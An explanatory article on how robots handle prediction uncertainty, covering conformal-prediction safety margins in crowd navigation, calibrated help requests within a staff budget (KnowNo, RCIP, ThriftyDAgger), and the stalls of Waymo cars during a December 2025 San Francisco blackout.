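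*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with people who react to the robot. Changing the planner changes how they move, which makes the old calibration data misleading. The method therefore starts with the widest margin, which makes the robot very cautious at first, and shrinks it between episodes, always allowing for the change in behaviour. In case studies with a car and a pedestrian and with several quadcopters, the method kept its coverage at the target. Without that allowance, conformal prediction fell short of the target in the early episodes with the pedestrian.

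### Why a planner can run out of plans

Many planners use an optimiser, a program that searches for the best path that satisfies a list of constraints. If the safety margins are hard constraints, the optimiser rejects any path that enters one, even slightly, so wide margins can rule out every path.

A robot in a corridor 3 m wide might meet two people walking towards it side by side, with their centres 2 m apart. If the robot's radius and a person's radius total 0.6 m, passing midway between them leaves a gap of 0.4 m on each side. A safety margin of 0.35 m would allow that path, but 0.45 m would not. As the people come closer, their margins also reach the spot where the robot is standing, so staying put breaks the constraint too. If the robot cannot back away fast enough, no permitted plan exists. The optimiser then returns an error instead of the least bad path, and the robot needs another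 rule, usually to brake.

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) designs the constraints so that a planner with a solution at the start will have one at every later step. It leaves to future work changes in how other people or vehicles behave, which adaptive margins are meant to handle.

A soft constraint avoids the error by penalising an intrusion instead of forbidding it. The optimiser always returns a path, but that path may be unsafe. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore check the path separately, an approach they call relax-then-verify.

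1. The planner forecasts each person's path over 12 steps and sets a margin for each step from recent errors.
2. The optimiser finds a path to the goal, with penalties for coming close to people.
3. A separate check certifies the path only if the robot stays outside the margin, plus a required clearance, for every tracked person at all 12 steps.
4. If the path fails, the same check tests a small set of fallback manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down, and braking straight ahead or in a turn. The robot takes the best one that passes.
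5. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that it had no certified action.

The robot carries out only the first command of the chosen path and then starts again. CoCoNav also updates its margins differently, by raising the margin itself slightly after each miss, lowering it slightly after each success, and adding a correction based on the running total of misses. As a result, two surprises are less likely to make the margin infinite.

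Guo and colleagues simulated a 10 m by 10 m area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran each planner ten times per setting. With 8 or 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. With 8 pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that used Dixit and colleagues' adaptive margins as constraints averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. ST-Planner, which replans without such margins, collided in every run of that setting. With 12 pedestrians crossing the robot's path, ST-Planner and MPPI, a planner that averages many sampled paths, each reached the goal in only 10% of runs.

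A further test, with 8 people moving at random, compared the parts of the method.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margins as constraints | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| CoCoNav | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

CoCoNav stopped the freezing here but did not reduce collisions. With so few runs, the difference between 10% and 20% could easily be chance. The table also shows that a run could count as successful even if the robot hit someone. Without the separate check, the robot took 26.8 seconds and its average closest distance to a person was 0.52 m. With the check, it took two seconds longer and that distance grew by four centimetres. Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot, but give no collision or success rates for it.

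CoCoNav's guarantee limits the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone:

share of unsafe steps ≤ ε + *r* + *b* + *u*.

Here *b* is the share of steps on which the robot failed to track a nearby person, *u* is the share on which it had no certified action, and *r* is an allowance for the finite length of the run. Guo and colleagues do not report values for *b* or *u*. If the robot had no certified action on 15% of steps, a target of 10% would become a limit of at least 25%. The allowance *r* also shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log *T*. With the constant in its formula set to 1, *r* would still be about 11 percentage points after a million steps, so a designer would need a much smaller constant to get a useful limit.

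CoCoNav would reject even more paths in a dense crowd, because its safety margin grows with the number of people. It combines everyone's forecast errors into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and keeps a margin of about that size from each person. If every forecast is off by 0.3 m, the combined error is 0.6 m for 4 people and 1.04 m for 12. The busiest simulation had 12 people in 100 m², or 0.12 people per square metre, whereas the reactive robot in the Caltech dining hall froze above 0.55 people per square metre.

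### Margins shaped by direction and by the worst cases

A robot can also learn to respect margins through reinforcement learning. A neural network, called a policy, learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards and which bring penalties. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the policy adaptive margins as input and penalised it when the robot entered them. They tested it in simulation with 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m area.

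In crowds like those in training, the policy reached the goal in 96.9% of runs and collided in 2.9%. The same network trained without margins collided in 7.3%. The policy with margins took 17.5 seconds, 36% longer than the 12.9 seconds without them. When a fifth of the people could move at up to twice the robot's top speed, the policy with margins collided in 12.8% of runs, about half the rate without them. Yao and colleagues also used the policy to drive a real wheeled robot outdoors through sparse and dense crowds.

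Their margins are circles, but forecast errors are often larger in one direction. Suppose forecasts of a walking person are wrong by up to 0.8 m along the direction of travel and 0.2 m to either side. A circle that covers these errors has a radius of 0.8 m and an area of 2.0 m². An ellipse fitted to these errors has an area of 0.5 m² and lets the robot pass 0.6 m closer on either side.

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, learn such an ellipse for each person during the run. If *e* is a past forecast error with a sideways and a forward component, the method averages *ee*ᵀ over the past errors. This gives a 2 × 2 matrix that records how large the errors were in each direction. Rescaling it to have determinant 1 gives a matrix *S* that describes only the shape. Each new error then gets the score

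*d* = √(*e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*).

In the example, an error of 0.8 m forwards and one of 0.2 m sideways both score 0.4, so the same threshold works for both directions. An adaptive rule like the one above then sets the size of the ellipse.

The method also trains the policy to avoid rare, very bad runs. Suppose 95 of 100 training runs have a safety cost of 2 and the other five have a cost of 40. The average is 3.9, which is within the method's limit of 8. But the average over the worst 5% of runs, called the conditional value at risk, is 40. The method compares that average with the limit and raises the penalty for risky behaviour until that average comes down.

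Li and colleagues also simulated 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m area and ran 250 episodes with each of five random seeds. Their main baseline was the policy of Yao and colleagues.

| Crowd | Collisions, circles to ellipses | Goal reached, circles to ellipses | Average time, circles to ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training crowd | 2.7% to 2.2% | 97.3% to 97.8% | 17.5 s to 17.0 s |
| People crossing the route | 26.8% to 21.4% | 70.6% to 77.7% | 18.8 s to 17.4 s |
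| People merging into the route | 19.9% to 13.3% | 77.4% to 84.8% | 31.7 s to 27.2 s |
| People speeding up | 30.1% to 24.3% | 69.8% to 75.4% | 17.8 s to 17.0 s |

The robot became safer and quicker in all four crowds, which suggests that the circles had wasted space. Part of the gain came from training on the worst cases, not from the ellipses. With the same training but circular margins, 25.5% of runs with crossing pedestrians ended in a collision, and the ellipses reduced this to 21.4%. When people sped up, the ellipses made a difference of less than one percentage point.

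However, Li and colleagues cap the size of the margins so that the robot can keep moving, and they acknowledge that the nominal 90% coverage is then no longer guaranteed. Ten seconds into the runs with crossing pedestrians, the ellipses contained the person's next position in only 74% of cases, and the circles in 52%. The margins also affect the policy only through its inputs and penalties, so the robot can still enter them. Li and colleagues showed that the software runs on a laptop in a demonstration with a real wheeled robot, but they give no collision rates from that demonstration.

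Margins can adapt to the place as well as to the person. Kumar and colleagues tested learned margins in simulated offices and other buildings. The robot spent 2.9% of its path very close to obstacles with learned margins, compared with 1.8% with fixed margins, yet more trips succeeded with the learned ones. The learned margins kept the robot well clear of obstacles at doorways and corners, where an error was most likely to matter, and let it pass closer in wide passages. In one office, they reduced the average trip from 21.0 to 19.3 seconds.

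### Training for denser crowds

The policies above were trained at about 0.14 people per square metre. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* describes a policy trained at 1.2 to 1.8 people per square metre (11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m area) and tested at up to 2.3 (21 pedestrians). The method changes two parts of the training and uses no forecast margins.

The first change keeps the network's input stable as the crowd grows. The robot lists a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, in order of distance, and adds a few summary figures about the rest of the crowd. Without this limit, extra people fill inputs that were always empty in training. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision then fell from 94% to 25% with 17 pedestrians, one more than in training.

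The second change scales down the penalty for coming close to people as more of them surround the robot. If the penalty adds up across everyone nearby, every movement in a dense crowd scores badly, and the robot tends to stand still or back away. With 21 pedestrians, scaling the penalty raised collision-free success from 80% to 86%.

The study compared the policy with several others over 500 simulated runs per density. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision was as follows.

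| Planner | 11 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| The new policy | 96% | 86% |
| ORCA, a geometric collision-avoidance rule | 95% | 75% |
| LSTM-RL, a policy with a memory of earlier steps | 91% | 75% |
| SARL, an earlier learned policy | 47% | 10% |

The new policy was nearly stationary on fewer than 1% of time steps at every density, while ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, even though it received everyone's exact position and speed. But the new policy has no formal safety guarantee. With 21 pedestrians, it collided or failed to reach the goal in about one run in seven. Most of these failures were collisions, since it nearly always reached the goal. All the tests used simulated pedestrians who followed fixed rules.

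### Doing less instead of stopping

A robot that cannot certify its whole plan may still be able to take a more limited action, such as moving slowly. Slowing down helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s but less than 5 cm from 0.3 m/s. Slowing down also gives the robot more time to look again before it reaches the spot it is unsure about.

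A robot can also carry out only the first part of its plan, while the forecasts are still fairly precise. In the previous section's example of a walking person, the 95% region covers 7 m² after two seconds but only 0.6 m² after half a second. A robot that commits to half a second of movement and then looks again has to avoid a much smaller area, provided it can still stop at the end.

*Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot that pushes an object across a table. A learned policy proposes eight commands at a time, and a separate model forecasts how the object will move. The controller allows the longest opening sequence of these commands, or prefix, in which the calibrated limit on the forecast error stays within a tolerance, and then observes the scene again.

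If each of ten independent decisions has a 90% chance of staying within that limit, the chance of at least one miss is 65%. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate the limit on whole episodes and score each episode by its worst error, much as the household planner KnowNo does with whole tasks. This guarantees a 90% chance that every allowed step of a new episode stays within the limit, if the episode resembles the calibration episodes. The researchers compared the rules on recordings from a simulated task with a T-shaped block, using a tolerance of 32 pixels.

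| Rule | Average steps allowed, of 8 | Episodes with an excessive error, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow the whole plan | 8.0 | 47 |
| Calibrate on separate decisions | 6.9 | 29 |
| Calibrate on whole episodes | 4.0 | 4 |

In live simulation, the guarantee did not hold when a limit calibrated on human demonstrations was applied to a different policy. Errors were excessive in 15 of 60 episodes (25%), well above the 10% target. After recalibration on the policy's own runs, the number fell to two, but the controller requested 55 new plans per 100 actions instead of 29. The number of completed tasks rose only from six to seven.

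A simpler rule, which checked the forecast after every action and replanned if the error exceeded one pixel, did about as well. It had an excessive error in one episode and made 51 new plans per 100 actions. The calibrated prefix is therefore useful mainly because it sets a limit before the robot moves, which matters when the robot cannot observe every intermediate step.

The method can also freeze the robot. On recordings of a real robot pushing a rectangular object, it allowed 4.5 steps on average with a tolerance of 2 mm, and five of 60 episodes had an excessive error. With a tolerance of 1 mm, it made no errors because it allowed no steps, so the robot would have done no work. For a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine calibration episodes to allow any steps, however many decisions each episode contains.

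When the permitted prefix is empty, the robot has to do something else, such as look at the scene again or ask a person a question. In the live simulation, Li and colleagues let the robot take one step anyway to avoid a deadlock. This happened after only 31 of 5,042 requests for a plan, but the guarantee does not cover those steps.

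## How can the error rate be set to fit a help budget?

The help budget is the number of requests that staff can answer properly in a given time. A designer can test several error rates on recorded tasks, measure how often the robot would have asked for help at each, and choose the lowest error rate that keeps requests within the budget. A small budget requires a high error rate, unless the robot gets a better model or saves its requests for decisions where a mistake would matter most.

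### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The approach goes back to KnowNo, the household planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. In their main example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the metal one could start a fire.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
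2. The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is correct. The probability it assigns to each letter is that option's confidence score. Here the scores are 0.44 for putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 for the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 for the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 for the metal bowl in the landfill bin.
3. Conformal prediction removes every option that scores below a calibrated threshold, in this case 0.21. Both microwave options survive.
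4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it sends a help request. Here it asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one.

Scoring each option's letter instead of its full sentence avoids a bias against long options. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Ren and colleagues tried calibrating on sentence probabilities in a simulation with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks". The robot asked for help in every task, compared with 79% of tasks when calibrated on letter probabilities.

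### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks. If the prediction set contains the right option, the robot either carries it out directly or offers it to a person, who picks it. The robot therefore fails only when the set omits the right option, and conformal prediction limits how often that happens.

Any single calibration set may be unrepresentative, so Ren and colleagues add a margin. They use 400 calibration tasks and calibrate at an error rate low enough that the promised rate would hold for 99% of such sets. By their formula, a designer who wants to promise ε = 15% has to calibrate at about 11%. The robot therefore asks for help more often than it would with a larger calibration set.

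KnowNo scores a whole task by the lowest score the right option received at any step. If the right options in a three-step task scored 0.70, 0.35 and 0.60, the task scores 0.35. The lowest score is above the threshold exactly when all the scores are, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what comes later. The calibration recordings are made as if the robot had taken the right action at every earlier step. This does no harm, because the whole task already counts as a failure at the first step where the set omits the right option.

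The guarantee covers the plan but not the movements that carry it out. With a real robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the robot's movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time.

### How often the robot asked

The table gives KnowNo's measured help rates. Most experiments had a target success rate of 85%, and one had a target of 75%.

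| Experiment | Target | Average set size | Tasks with a help request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and bowls, unusual names | 85% | 1.18 | 18% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague directions | 85% | 2.23 | 69% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague quantities | 85% | 2.17 | 79% |
| Real kitchen robot, mixed instructions | 85% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Real two-armed robot, every instruction ambiguous | 85% | not given | 92% |
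| Real arm sorting three toy foods | 75% | 1.72 per step | 92% |

The last robot asked for help at 58% of its steps. If requests were independent across a task's three steps, 93% of tasks (1 − 0.42³) would include at least one, close to the measured 92%. A help rate that looks moderate per step can therefore mean an interruption in almost every task.

These rates come from PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, and a robot using a current model would probably ask for help less often. With the older GPT-3.5, the kitchen planner kept its 87% plan success but asked for help in 86% of tasks, because conformal prediction compensates for a weaker model by triggering more requests. Some requests would remain with any model, because "next to the bowl" doesn't specify which side the person means.

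Many of the requests did not change the result. Without help, the kitchen planner's first choice was right in 62% of tasks. Asking for help in 67% of tasks raised the success rate to 87%, so about 25 of every 67 requests turned a failure into a success. In the other 42, the first choice was already right or the right option was not in the set.

This comparison can also show that a budget is too small. One request can rescue at most one task, so the success rate cannot exceed the success rate without help plus the share of tasks in which the robot asks for help. The kitchen robot would have needed requests in at least 23% of tasks to reach 85%, however well it chose when to ask.

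### Why smaller prediction sets can mean more requests

If the model's scores are true probabilities, conformal prediction produces the smallest sets of options, on average, of any method with the same guarantee. Ren and colleagues describe this as minimal help. But the robot asks for help once whether a set holds two options or five, so the help rate depends only on the share of sets that hold more than one option.

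Suppose two planners each handle ten tasks. The first produces five sets of one option and five sets of three, so its average set size is 2.0 and it asks for help five times. The second produces two sets of one option and eight sets of two, so its average is smaller, at 1.8, but it asks for help eight times.

The same thing happened in the experiments above, where vague quantities led to slightly smaller sets than vague directions but to more requests. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions. This version reduced the average set in the kitchen from 2.22 options to 1.86, mainly by shortening sets of three or four. Shorter lists may be easier to answer, but the help rate stayed at 67%.

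A designer with a help budget has to measure the help rate directly, because the result about set size does not show that robots using conformal prediction need the least human intervention. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) draw that inference in *Introspective Planning*, but Ren and colleagues left minimising the intervention rate to future work.

### A worked example with 15 answers a day

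In an invented example, a household robot service handles 100 tasks a day, and its staff can properly answer 15 requests for help. The planner's first choice is right in 78% of tasks. The designer replays recorded tasks that the planner has not seen before, recalculates the threshold for each value of the error rate ε, and counts the requests and failures.

| Error rate ε | Requests per 100 tasks | Failures per 100 tasks |
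|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | 0 | 22 |
| 20% | 3 | 20 |
| 15% | 9 | 15 |
| 12% | 14 | 12 |
| 10% | 19 | 10 |
| 8% | 24 | 8 |
| 5% | 38 | 5 |
| 2% | 61 | 2 |

The smallest error rate ε that fits the help budget is 12%. At that rate, the designer accepts about 12 failures a day, ten fewer than if the robot never asked for help. If 12 failures are too many, changing ε will not help. The service needs more staff, a better model or a narrower range of tasks.

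A graph of success against requests, sometimes called a question-budget curve, shows how much each extra request achieves. Lowering ε from 15% to 12% prevents three failures a day and takes five more requests. Lowering it from 5% to 2% also prevents three failures but takes 23 more requests. With this budget of 15 requests a day, no threshold could reduce failures below seven, because each request can rescue at most one of the 22 tasks that would otherwise fail. Better confidence scores could reduce failures from 12 a day to as few as seven.

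The budget is a daily limit, but the table gives averages. If tasks are independent, a robot that averages 14 requests a day will exceed the limit of 15 on about one day in three. To keep that to fewer than one day in twenty, the designer needs an average of about ten, which means setting ε to 15%.

### Why the choice of ε needs separate data

The designer should not choose ε on the same tasks that set the final threshold. If those tasks happen to be easier than usual, the right options will have high scores, the prediction sets will be small, and the robot might appear to ask for help only 15 times per 100 tasks even at ε = 8%. The designer would then promise an 8% failure rate, but the robot would fail more often than that on ordinary tasks.

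The conformal guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets, for an error rate ε fixed in advance. A designer who picks ε because it seems to fit the help budget on one calibration set is more likely to pick a very low value when that set happens to make few help requests seem necessary, so the guarantee no longer applies to the chosen value.

Splitting the recorded tasks into three groups solves the problem.

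1. On the first group, the designer tries all the error rates and chooses one.
2. On the second group, the designer calculates the threshold for that error rate only. The choice did not depend on these tasks, so the usual guarantee holds.
3. On the third group, the designer measures the help rate with the final threshold.

The third measurement is still uncertain. If the robot asks for help in 14% of 400 test tasks, the true help rate could plausibly be between 11% and 17%, and the upper part of that range exceeds the budget.

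A designer with too little data to split can instead use a wider margin and choose any error rate ε after seeing the data. With 400 tasks and 99% confidence, one error rate fixed in advance needs a margin of about four percentage points, as in KnowNo. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin that covers all error rates at once, √(ln 100 / 800), or about 7.6 points. To promise an error rate of at most 15%, the designer would then have to calibrate at about 7%, and the robot would ask for help much more often.

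### Limiting errors and requests together

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents RCIP, a method that lets the designer set one limit on errors and another on requests for help. RCIP predicts a person's possible intentions and works out which action each one calls for. If two possible intentions lead to the same action, such as putting a carrot in the same bin, the robot does not need to ask which is right.

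RCIP adjusts the threshold and also a "temperature", a number that controls how spread out the model's scores are. For each combination, a statistical test on 400 calibration tasks checks whether the error rate and the help rate are both within their limits. Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so RCIP requires stronger evidence from each test to keep the chance of accepting any bad setting below 1%. The designer can then choose among the accepted settings without collecting a second calibration set.

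Sometimes no setting passes. In a simulation with two cars and five narrow hallways, tightening both limits gradually reduced the number of valid settings to zero. This is useful to know before the robot goes into service, because it means the data cannot show that the robot will stay within both limits.

The guarantee on how often the robot asks for help is weaker for tasks with several steps. One wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike the calibration data, where the measured help rate no longer applies. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the error limit to the help limit to bound the share of tasks that include a request. In the worked example, a designer who accepts 12% errors and wants at most 15% of tasks to include a request would have to calibrate the help rate at 3%, which may well be impossible.

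They compared RCIP with KnowNo at equal targets, 85% for the simulations and 75% for the real robots.

| Experiment | Success without help | Success with RCIP | Help rate, KnowNo | Help rate, RCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars in hallways | 59% | 86% | 58% | 27% |
| Simulated robot following a person at home | 61% | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| Real arm sorting household objects | 58% | 76% | 98% | 87% |
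| Real two-armed robot sorting objects | 40% | 75% | 93% | 85% |

The savings of 11 and 8 percentage points on the real robots are plausible, but the simulated savings are harder to accept. A robot that never asks for help can only act on its first choice, so a help rate of 0% should leave success at about 61%, not 86%. In the hallways, a gain of 27 points from a help rate of 27% would mean that every request prevented a failure. The simulated help rates may not be measured per whole task, as the success rates are.

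### Starting from the budget

A designer can also fix the number of requests for help first and accept whatever success rate follows. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot that learns from human demonstrations and hands control to a person when it needs help.

The robot monitors novelty and risk. Novelty is how much several copies of its policy, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations, disagree about what to do. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task. The robot monitors risk as well as novelty because it can get stuck in a familiar situation, for instance when a ring it is trying to place over a peg wedges against the side.

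The designer chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help. The software then sets each threshold so that only this share of past states exceeded it. For example, with 1,000 past states and a budget of 1%, the risk threshold lies just below the ten highest risk values.

In a simulated peg task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues consider each rate approximately within the budget, but the total is almost twice the budget because each threshold was set for the full 1%. A designer who wants a total of 1% should divide it between the two thresholds.

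A budget per step also allows more requests than it seems to. An attempt at the task lasted up to 175 steps, and the trained robot asked for help 1.35 times per successful attempt. The service in the worked example can answer only 0.15 requests per task, a ninth as many. If its tasks lasted 175 steps, its budget would allow requests on less than 0.1% of steps.

With help, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 73 of 100 without it. But the method does not guarantee any success rate, and the share of steps on which the robot asks for help will change if it meets harder situations than before.

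Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The two earlier methods in the table call for help when they predict that the robot's action would differ too much from a person's.

| Method | Help requests | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
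| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger made only slightly fewer requests for help than robots using LazyDAgger, but they completed almost twice as many tasks. This suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their number, although the study had only ten participants.

### Cheap questions and expensive corrections

Fifteen requests may take a few minutes or more than an hour, depending on how many need a corrected movement instead of a short answer. Yuan and colleagues handle the two kinds of request differently.

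Their robot first generates several candidate movements. A learned model predicts the result of each one, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The vision-language model then chooses the description that best fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns the scores for these options into a prediction set.

- If the set holds one movement, the robot carries it out.
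- If it holds more than one option, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person wants the object on the left or the right.
- If it holds only "none of the above", a person takes control and demonstrates the correction.

The robot learns from each demonstration, so it should need fewer later. KnowNo has no equivalent, because it assumes the robot can carry out whichever plan the person selects.

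A help budget set in minutes accounts for some requests taking longer than others. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as the number of handovers multiplied by the time each one takes, counting both switching attention and helping. If switching takes one minute, a question half a minute and a correction five minutes, then twelve questions and three corrections take 36 minutes. Fifteen corrections, the same number of requests, would take 90 minutes.

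Yuan and colleagues also try to stop the robot from guessing when an instruction is ambiguous. In one of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, which happened to be the one the person meant. The task counted as a success without a request for help, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

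Yuan and colleagues label every acceptable option in the calibration data and calibrate on the one with the lowest score. The prediction set is then likely to include both drawers, so the robot asks. They report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that choose among candidate movements without calibration. But the stricter scoring makes the sets larger, so the robot uses more of its question budget.

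### Getting more from the same number of requests

A low help rate can be a bad sign, because the robot may be confident when it is wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore measure two errors separately. The overask rate is the share of clear tasks in which the robot is uncertain, and the overstep rate is the share of confident decisions that are wrong. They also count badly chosen questions. For example, a robot asked to bring a soda might offer Coke, Sprite and an apple. This would count as a success under the usual measures because one of the options is right.

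Liang and colleagues' method, introspective planning, gives the language model worked examples before it scores the options. The researchers first show the model 400 tasks with the right answers and have it explain why those answers are right. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar explanations, and the model writes its own reasoning before choosing. This tends to raise the scores of right options, so the calibrated threshold can be higher, which excludes more wrong options. The researchers report fewer unnecessary questions with the same statistical guarantee.

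Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, study a robot that has to find the object an instruction refers to. Its model might confuse disinfectant with hairspray and be confident in the mistake, so the researchers get the confidence score from outside the model. They look up similar labelled cases and estimate how often the model was right in them. If there are few similar cases, the situation is unfamiliar, and if there are many but the model was often wrong, it is unreliable in that kind of situation.

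On one standard set of images, the method raised the accuracy of Molmo, a vision-language model, at identifying objects only from 78.3% to 79.6%. But a measure of how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones rose from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100. With better ranking, a robot on a help budget can use the same 15 questions to catch more of its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in two ways. One version of the robot forms a conformal prediction set and asks about the objects in it until it finds the right one. The other version has no fixed error rate. It plans several steps ahead and weighs what it expects to learn from asking a question or moving an obstacle against the penalty for that action.

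### When is a question worth its cost?

The simplest form of this trade-off concerns a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the robot's first choice is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. If the robot acts, its expected loss is *pL*. If it asks and the person answers correctly, the cost is *c*. The robot should therefore ask when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

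This resembles the rule with λ in the first section, except that a question counts against the robot whether or not its first choice was wrong. The threshold falls as the loss rises, so one threshold cannot suit every task. In the table below, the losses are again invented, and asking one question counts as a loss of 1.

| Task | Loss from an error | Ask when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
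| Bring a drink | 5 | 20% |
| Throw away a document | 100 | 1% |
| Heat a bowl that may be metal | 2,000 | 0.05% |

A robot that is 97% sure should bring the drink without asking, but should ask before throwing away the document or heating the bowl. If it used the 20% threshold for every task, it would take serious risks without asking, while the 0.05% threshold would make it ask about almost every drink.

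The loss also depends on which action the robot is about to take. KnowNo asks about the two bowls because both options pass the threshold. Under the cost rule, the robot would consider what happens if its first choice, the plastic bowl, is wrong. If the bowl's score of 0.44 were a true probability, the chance of error would be 56%. Heating the plastic bowl by mistake is only a nuisance, so the robot should go ahead if that is less than about 1.8 times as bad as asking a question. If the metal bowl had the higher score, the possible fire would justify a question even at a very small chance of error.

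Conformal prediction can approximate this rule with a separate error rate, ε, for each class of hazard, but low error rates require a lot of data. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases of that class, and 0.05% requires at least 1,999. With fewer cases, the robot will always ask for help. Even with enough cases, ε is an average over the class, whereas *p* refers to one decision.

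If the help budget lets staff answer only 15 requests, the *c* of each request includes the lost chance to ask about another task. The robot reduces its expected loss most by asking about the 15 tasks with the highest *pL*.

Suppose 80 of the day's 100 tasks are ordinary, with a 10% chance of an error that causes a loss of 5. The other 20 are hazardous, with a 2% chance of an error that causes a loss of 500. The expected loss is 0.5 for each ordinary task and 10 for each hazardous one.

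| How the robot uses its 15 requests | Expected failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | 8.4 | 240 |
| It asks where an error is most likely | 6.9 | 232.5 |
| It asks where the expected loss is highest | 8.1 | 90 |

Asking about the most likely errors gives the better success rate but hardly reduces the loss, because all 15 requests go to ordinary tasks. Asking about the tasks with the highest expected loss leaves more failures but removes most of the danger, so a designer who looks only at the success rate would choose the wrong policy. The robot should also postpone the five hazardous tasks that it cannot ask about, if delaying each one adds less than 10 units of loss.

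In practice, the day's tasks are not known in advance. The designer can set the cut-off from past days, as ThriftyDAgger does, at the value of *pL* that 15% of earlier tasks exceeded. This works only if the estimates of *p* are good, and good estimates are hardest to get for rare, severe errors. Estimating a 2% chance of error as 0.2% would reduce the estimated expected loss of a hazardous task from 10 to 1. An estimate of 0.05% would put it below that of an ordinary task, and the robot would stop asking about the hazardous task.

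## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

When one event makes many robots unsure, their help requests arrive together, and staff who can easily handle a normal day's requests fall behind. The robots then wait wherever they stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when some of its cars waited at dark traffic lights until someone confirmed that they could cross.

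### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars get help through remote assistance, in which remote staff answer a car's questions but do not steer it. Waymo (2026) explained how this failed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the blackout, says that these checks date from the company's early deployment and needed to change to match its current scale.

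The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. The filing gives most of the day's timeline.

- **12 PM:** Some traffic signals were already dark, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **3 PM:** Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power.
- **5 PM:** Requests for confirmation rose far above their normal volume, and answers slowed down.
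- **5:55 PM:** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. According to the blog post, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

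Several accounts, including those of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged about two stops each. Waymo also says that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, since some cars were stuck in congestion or waiting behind another vehicle. The company says it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed help without an expert review of each case.

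The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts a car that waited two minutes the same as one that waited an hour. If each stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would still have stood still for a total of 53 hours. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

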